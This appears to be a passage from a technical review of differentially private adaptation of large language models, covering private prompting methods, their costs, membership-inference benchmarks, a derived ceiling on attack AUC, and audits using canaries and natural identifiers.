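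This reversal has two caveats. PromptPATE's small ε limits only what users can learn about the private examples, which Anthropic would still receive. The Claude average may also combine scores from two models, because its SST2 and Trec scores are identical to those Duan and colleagues reported in 2023 for the first version of Claude.

PromptDPSGD, the group's other 2023 method, did badly in this comparison even though it ran on an open model. Hanke and colleagues found no settings that worked on Mpqa, a task with two possible answers, where it scored 50 percent, no better than guessing. Performance therefore depends heavily on how the owner trains the model, not only on whether the model is open.

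The cost advantage also depends on the model. DP-FewShotGen and DP-OPT cost less in total than private LoRA on Vicuna or Llama 3. But RoBERTa Large, with only 355 million parameters, cost less than DP-OPT and was more accurate on average, so the cheapest option with good accuracy was still an open model.

Open models had a much larger advantage in summarizing chat conversations from the SAMSum dataset. Private LoRA on BART-Large, an open model about the size of RoBERTa Large, scored 39.1 on ROUGE-L, while DP-ICL on GPT-3 Davinci scored 31.8. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. The estimated cost was about $4 for private LoRA and about $666 for DP-ICL.

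DP-ICL cost $666 because it queries 100 teachers for each answer, which adds up to a million calls to the model for 10,000 answers. Each call takes about 333 tokens, which cost $0.00067 at May 2024 prices. A method that produces one reusable prompt would need only 10,000 calls, plus those for making the prompt. Hanke and colleagues built such a method for text generation, PromptPATEGen, but reported results for it only on open models. Their experiment therefore does not show that summarising with a closed model must be this expensive.

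Models that have learned the style of the reference summaries also tend to score higher on ROUGE-L. BART-Large had already been trained on another summarisation task and was then fine-tuned with LoRA on more than 14,000 SAMSum conversations. Hanke and colleagues read GPT-4 Turbo's summaries and found them correct but longer than the references.

Hanke and colleagues priced open models using a graphics processor rented at $0.69 per hour, but their privacy argument assumes that the data owner runs the model locally. On a rented machine, the cloud company hosts the training data and the queries. An owner who wants both low cost and privacy must either trust that company or buy hardware and use it enough to justify the price.

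Hanke and colleagues also found that private fine-tuning weakened the safety of Mixtral, a larger open model, less than ordinary fine-tuning did. They fine-tuned it on SAMSum, which includes some abusive conversations. Without a safety prompt, the original model complied with 36 percent of harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 64 percent, and private fine-tuning at ε = 8 raised it to 48 percent. Hanke and colleagues attribute the smaller increase to DPSGD's limit on the influence of each unsafe example, although noisy training may also change the model less. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) investigated how well a privacy budget of 8 protects the training records.

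### Newer models and methods

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones these scores and prices describe. On SST2, accuracy with an instruction alone had already risen from 76.3 percent for GPT-3 Babbage to 92.7 percent for the first Claude, leaving little room for private examples to improve it. Better open models strengthen the case for local adaptation, because the data owner gives up less by avoiding a closed one. Changes to closed services can also make a method unusable. Hanke and colleagues could not run DP-FewShotGen on OpenAI's newer chat interface, apparently because OpenAI had restricted access to token probabilities to prevent model theft.

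Research on private prompting has continued, mostly on how private data leaks to users through the model's answers. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) selects private examples that resemble the user's question. *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) adds public data to the private examples, and *Private PoEtry* (2026) changes how private in-context learning combines predictions from different examples. If the language model is closed, its provider still receives any private examples that these methods place in prompts.

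The lab's own newer method, POST, addresses that leak. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*. Some providers, such as NVIDIA, let customers train soft prompts if they upload their data. POST lets the data stay with the customer, in three steps:

1. The provider makes a small, weak imitation of its large model and sends it to the data owner. In the main experiment, Llama 2 7B shrank from 32 layers to 2.
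2. The owner trains a soft prompt on the small model, using PromptDPSGD, and sends only the prompt back.
3. The provider adjusts the prompt to the large model with public texts. It trains the prompt to reproduce the small model's predictions, and also the change in those predictions that the original prompt caused.

The third step is necessary because a soft prompt is tuned to the model it was trained on. A private SST2 prompt moved directly to Llama 2 scored 53.6 percent, barely better than chance. After the adjustment, it scored 89.9 percent at ε = 8. Llama 2 scored 78.7 percent without a prompt and 90.6 percent with private training directly on it.

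POST's performance depends heavily on the choice of public texts. On a news classification task, it scored 82.6 percent with other news articles as the public data but 75.2 percent with tweets, below the 76.6 percent scored with no prompt. The provider cannot check the choice against the private data. Wang and colleagues report that POST beats DP-OPT by 17 points on SST2, but they ran DP-OPT with GPT-2 as its local model. Hong and colleagues had used the much stronger Vicuna 7B, so the comparison mainly shows that POST works with a weaker local model.

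POST requires the provider to create and share the small model, which Wang and colleagues designed to be too weak to replace the paid service. They tested POST on open models in place of closed ones. The provider still receives every query that users send to the large model. Wang and colleagues leave preventing this leak to research on encrypted inference, which Hanke and colleagues had judged to be at an early stage for models of this size.

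## 2025 and 2026: testing what differential privacy protects in practice

The private adaptation methods of 2023 and 2024 all start from a model already trained on large amounts of web text, usually without differential privacy. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, objected to calling the adapted model private, because the guarantee covers only the adaptation data and people whose data were in the pretraining text get "absolutely no privacy". Text on the public web can still be sensitive. A researcher may put contact details on a paper so that colleagues can ask about it, and other people's details end up on the web without their knowledge. If a "private" model reveals such details, its developers can only answer that they had not considered them worth protecting.

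Developers accept this because pretraining greatly improves private models. Tramèr and colleagues cite an image classifier that reached only 39 percent accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8 when trained on ImageNet alone, and another, pretrained on 4 billion web images, that reached 86.8 percent at ε = 1. They doubt that such gains carry over to sensitive data. Every class in CIFAR10, a common test for private training, also appears in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has little left to learn from the supposedly private images. Medical data may resemble web data much less.

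SprintML took up the objection in a 2024 workshop paper, *Auditing Empirical Privacy Protection of Private LLM Adaptations*, and then in the benchmark that Marek and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. Most of the benchmark addresses a related question, whether pretraining on similar text makes the private adaptation data easier to attack. The formal guarantee for the adaptation data holds whatever model the training starts from, but pretraining could change how much of the permitted leakage an attacker actually obtains.

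### The 2026 benchmark

Marek and colleagues adapted nine open models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Seven, from the Pythia and GPT-Neo families, were pretrained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection, so the group could check whether a given text had been in the pretraining data. The other two were OLMo models.

Four of the six adaptation datasets resembled the pretraining data. One consisted of books from the Pile's training set, and the other three were books, GitHub code and Enron emails from its validation set, which the models had not seen. The two datasets that differed from the pretraining data were SAMSum's chat conversations and German Wikipedia articles. The group compared prefix tuning, LoRA, full fine-tuning and fine-tuning only the last layer.

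Their strongest attack, robust membership inference, compares the adapted model's error on a candidate text with a reference model's. The attacker repeats this for many other texts, and the candidate's score is the share of them on which the adapted model improved less than on the candidate.

The best reference is a shadow model, which the attacker makes by adapting the same pretrained model in the same way on a different part of the same dataset. An attacker without such data can use the unadapted model instead. A simpler attack, Min-K%, needs no reference and uses only the least probable tokens in the candidate text. The table shows average AUCs for Pythia 1B.

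| Reference model | Adaptation data | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow model | Like pretraining data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Shadow model | Unlike | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Unadapted Pythia 1B | Like pretraining data | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Unadapted Pythia 1B | Unlike | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| None (Min-K%) | Like pretraining data | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| None (Min-K%) | Unlike | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

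Differential privacy helped even at ε = 8, where an attacker who could only download the pretrained model did little better than chance. To do much better, the attacker needed private records from the same source as the data owner's.

Marek and colleagues conclude from these results that adaptation data leak more when they resemble the pretraining data. They advise data owners to use LoRA and a very small ε (below 0.1), and to audit pretraining and adaptation together.

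Overlap with the pretraining data seems to matter little. At ε = 8, the average AUC was 0.76 for books that Pythia 1B had already seen and 0.77 for unseen books. The evidence that similarity to the pretraining data matters is weaker than it appears from the averages. On Pythia 1B at ε = 8, the difference comes from prefix tuning, which had an AUC of 0.90 on similar data and 0.63 on unlike data. The other three methods averaged 0.74 and 0.76, respectively. At ε = 8, similar data leaked more in six of the seven Pile-trained models. At ε = 0.1, it leaked more only in Pythia 1B, and five of the others showed the reverse.

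### The formal limit on AUC

The limit that differential privacy sets on membership inference also implies a ceiling on AUC. Suppose an attacker wrongly flags a share f of absent records as members and correctly flags a share t of the records that are present. If δ is negligible, differential privacy requires

t ≤ e^ε · f and 1 − f ≤ e^ε · (1 − t)

The second condition applies the same limit to the guess "not a member". The best curve of t against f that satisfies both conditions consists of two straight lines, which meet where f = 1/(1 + e^ε) and t = e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The area under this curve gives the ceiling:

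AUC ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 8 the ceiling is 0.9997, so an almost perfect attack would be consistent with the guarantee. The measured 0.78 is the result of one current attack, and a better attack could score higher without violating the guarantee.

At ε = 0.1 the ceiling on AUC is 0.525, and the averages of 0.61 and 0.64 are both above it. The AUC was 0.80 for full fine-tuning of Pythia 1B on GitHub code and 0.90 for full fine-tuning of Pythia 1.4B on German Wikipedia. The benchmark compares members and non-members of the same training run. Swapping a member for a non-member changes two records, but allowing for this raises the ceiling only to 0.55.

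Outside audits have measured less privacy loss than the stated budget allows. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a measured ε of about 1 for a model trained at ε = 4, using a simple attack and planted strings designed to be easy to memorise. Such a measurement is a lower limit on the true ε, so it should fall below the stated budget. By contrast, an AUC of 0.80 implies an ε of at least ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39, for a model whose stated budget was 0.1.

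Other results in the benchmark also suggest that something besides ordinary leakage raised these scores. On GitHub code, the AUC for full fine-tuning rose from 0.78 to 0.80 under the stricter privacy budget. The model trained at ε = 0.1 also predicted unseen code slightly worse than the unadapted Pythia 1B, with a loss (average prediction error) of 1.577 versus 1.539.

Marek and colleagues write that their attacker has "an exact understanding of the data split". Differential privacy holds even against an attacker who knows every other record, so this knowledge could explain the excess only if the attacker could use it to identify members without the adapted model. That could happen, for instance, if the shadow model had trained on the texts used as non-members, or if members and non-members differed systematically. The Enron emails show a small sign of such a difference. Min-K% had an AUC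 of 0.57 on GPT-Neo 1.3B with LoRA at every privacy level, including no privacy, but this is far below 0.80.

The score may also be due to differential privacy protecting chunks of text rather than whole files. Marek and colleagues joined all the texts in each dataset and cut the result into chunks of 256 tokens, or very roughly 200 English words. Each chunk counts as one record, so fourteen chunks from one code file, each with ε = 0.1, have a combined budget of 1.4, which is enough to permit an AUC of 0.80. This could explain the score if each file was either entirely in the training data or entirely out of it, but not if some of a file's chunks were in and others were out.

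An error in the training or accounting code is also possible. Marek and colleagues do not explain the scores above the ceiling, and their paper links no code to check. Whatever caused them may also have raised the scores at ε = 8, where the ceiling is too high to reveal a problem.

Even a short text that fits within one chunk may have less protection than its owner expects. Most implementations define ε by adding or removing a record, so ε limits what an attacker can learn about whether the record is present. According to *Beyond Membership* (2026), an ε computed this way overstates how well a record's attributes, such as its label, are protected. For example, an attacker may already know that a patient is in a dataset and want to learn the diagnosis. Changing the diagnosis amounts to removing one record and adding another, so an ε of 8 for membership can mean an ε of up to 16 for the diagnosis.

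### LoRA and very small budgets

The advice to use LoRA rests mainly on results from Pythia 1B. When LoRA and full fine-tuning predicted GitHub code equally well on that model, the attack had an AUC of 0.60 against LoRA and 0.83 against full fine-tuning. LoRA also took about 5 minutes to train on most datasets, compared with 18 to 20 for full fine-tuning. Results for the other models are less consistent. The table shows average AUCs at ε = 8 on data like the pretraining data, for attacks using a shadow model.

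| Model | Prefix tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

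LoRA leaked less than full fine-tuning in all seven models, though by only 0.01 on Pythia 1.4B. Prefix tuning leaked less than LoRA in four of the seven and much more in one. On the two OLMo models, LoRA leaked more than full fine-tuning when the data were unlike the pretraining data (0.94 against 0.80 on OLMo 2).

Some of the prefix-tuned models had learned little or had become much worse, so prefix tuning's low scores do not make it the better choice. On GitHub code, the prefix-tuned Pythia 1.4B had a loss of 2.56, compared with 1.75 for LoRA. On GPT-Neo 1.3B, the loss with prefix tuning exceeded 11, so the model was useless. Marek and colleagues tried to match the losses of the four methods but did not always succeed.

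Training settings can also affect leakage at a fixed ε. *Empirical Privacy Variance*, presented at ICML 2025, reports that tuning DPSGD for accuracy often weakens privacy in practice, even though the formal budget stays the same. A data owner who copies the benchmark's method and ε but uses a different learning rate or number of training steps may therefore get a different level of protection.

In these experiments, every Pythia 1B model adapted at ε = 0.1 had a higher loss on its own task than the unadapted model, whatever the method or dataset. With full fine-tuning on SAMSum, the word overlap between generated and reference text (ROUGE-1, on a scale to 100) fell from 38.8 at ε = 8 to 21.5 at ε = 0.1. Larger datasets could make small privacy budgets more practical, because the noise then has less effect on the average gradient.

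At ε = 8, adaptation clearly helped only on SAMSum. On the four datasets that resembled the pretraining data, it changed Pythia 1B's loss by at most about 2 percent, and often raised it. The benchmark's main warning therefore concerns adaptations that did little to improve the models it tested.

### Planted strings and memorised pretraining text

An attacker may also want to recover the contents of a private text. To test for this, Marek and colleagues put a "canary", a string of ten tokens, in front of 1 percent of the adaptation texts. They then used the adapted model's error to rank the planted string among 256 new strings of the same kind. They report the result as exposure, which is 8 if the planted string comes first and averages 1.44 if the model has not memorised it.

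Prefix tuning did worst without differential privacy. For random strings in data like the pretraining data, its average exposure was 7.41, compared with 5.98 for full fine-tuning, 3.03 for LoRA and 2.26 for the last layer only. At ε = 8, all four methods fell to between 1.54 and 1.63. Full fine-tuning was again the exception at ε = 0.1, where its exposure rose to 3.74, although stricter privacy should have lowered it.

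Elsewhere, Marek and colleagues describe prefix tuning as the method least vulnerable to extraction. That fits only their separate test of how much memorised *pretraining* text the adapted models could still reproduce. They gave each model the opening of a memorised passage and counted the passage as reproduced if the model continued it word for word. With most methods, the adapted models still reproduced more than 460 passages. Prefix tuning reduced the number to about 430 at ε = 0.1, but it also raised the loss on unseen books from 3.01 to 3.39, so the model may have reproduced fewer passages because it had become worse at predicting text in general.

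These results support Tramèr and colleagues' objection. Most of the memorised pretraining text was still recoverable after adaptation with differential privacy, as expected from the definition of differential privacy.

Marek and colleagues therefore propose four kinds of audit: of the pretraining data, of the adaptation data, of both together, and of the pretraining data after adaptation. In the joint audit, one coin flip decides whether a record enters the pretraining data and another decides whether it enters the adaptation data. The attacker sees both models and guesses the results of the flips. Marek and colleagues give the example of a patient who finds that a hospital's model reveals their data and wants to know which stage was responsible. If the record was in both datasets, a small ε limits only how much the hospital's training added to what the model reveals. The benchmark tests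 only the audits of the adaptation data and of the pretraining data after adaptation.

### Auditing with natural identifiers

The standard methods for auditing a model's pretraining plant strings in the data before training begins, and repeating the pretraining of a large model to do this would cost too much. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, instead use the many random strings in known formats that web text and code already contain, such as cryptographic hashes, shortened links and cryptocurrency addresses. An auditor can generate any number of new strings by the same process, and these differ from the originals only in not having been in the training data.

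For each real identifier, the auditor generates c − 1 alternatives and ranks all c candidates by how well the model predicts them. If the training satisfied ε-differential privacy, the chance of ranking the real one first is at most

e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε)

An auditor who succeeds more often than this can conclude that the true ε is larger. With two candidates, the formula is the same as the ceiling on AUC. With more candidates, a correct answer is stronger evidence because a lucky guess is less likely. If an auditor guessed all 197 identifiers correctly, the formula would show, at 95 percent confidence, an ε of at least about 4.2 with two candidates and 7.6 with 32.

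Rossi and colleagues tested the method with 197 identifiers from GitHub code. They knew of no open language model whose pretraining had used differential privacy, so they fine-tuned four Pythia models on the identifiers, with privacy budgets of 5, 10 and 100 and without differential privacy. Using 8 or 32 candidates raised the lower bound on ε above that of the earlier two-candidate method, mainly at large budgets. They trained these models only on identifiers, which would make up a tiny part of any real dataset. The method measures how well a model memorizes random strings, and notes about a patient may leak more or less than a hash does.

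The same identifiers can help people find out whether a model was pretrained on their data. Rossi and colleagues took 100 identifiers from each suspect dataset and tested whether the model ranked the real ones higher among alternatives than chance would predict. On Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and on OLMo 7B, the test identified every training dataset they tried, with no false positives. It can provide evidence in a dispute over training data, but it does not protect the data. Datasets without such identifiers need a substitute. For a set of maths problems, Rossi and colleagues created the alternatives by changing the numbers in each problem.

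### Different budgets for different people and rounds

The guarantees discussed so far give every record the same ε, so the most cautious person determines the noise level for everyone. In *Have it your way* (2023), Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues adapted DPSGD to give people individual privacy budgets. One version samples the records of people with larger budgets more often, and another clips their gradients less tightly. Individual budgets make the model more accurate than applying the strictest budget to everyone. However, a consent form would need to make clear how weak the guarantee is at a budget of ε = 8.

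In 2025, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues also let users in federated learning spend their privacy budgets unevenly over time. A model learns coarse patterns in early rounds, when it can tolerate more noise, and finer ones later. Users can therefore save budget early and add less noise towards the end without exceeding their total. As with distributed DP, a dishonest server could undermine the guarantee if users relied on other participants to add part of the noise.
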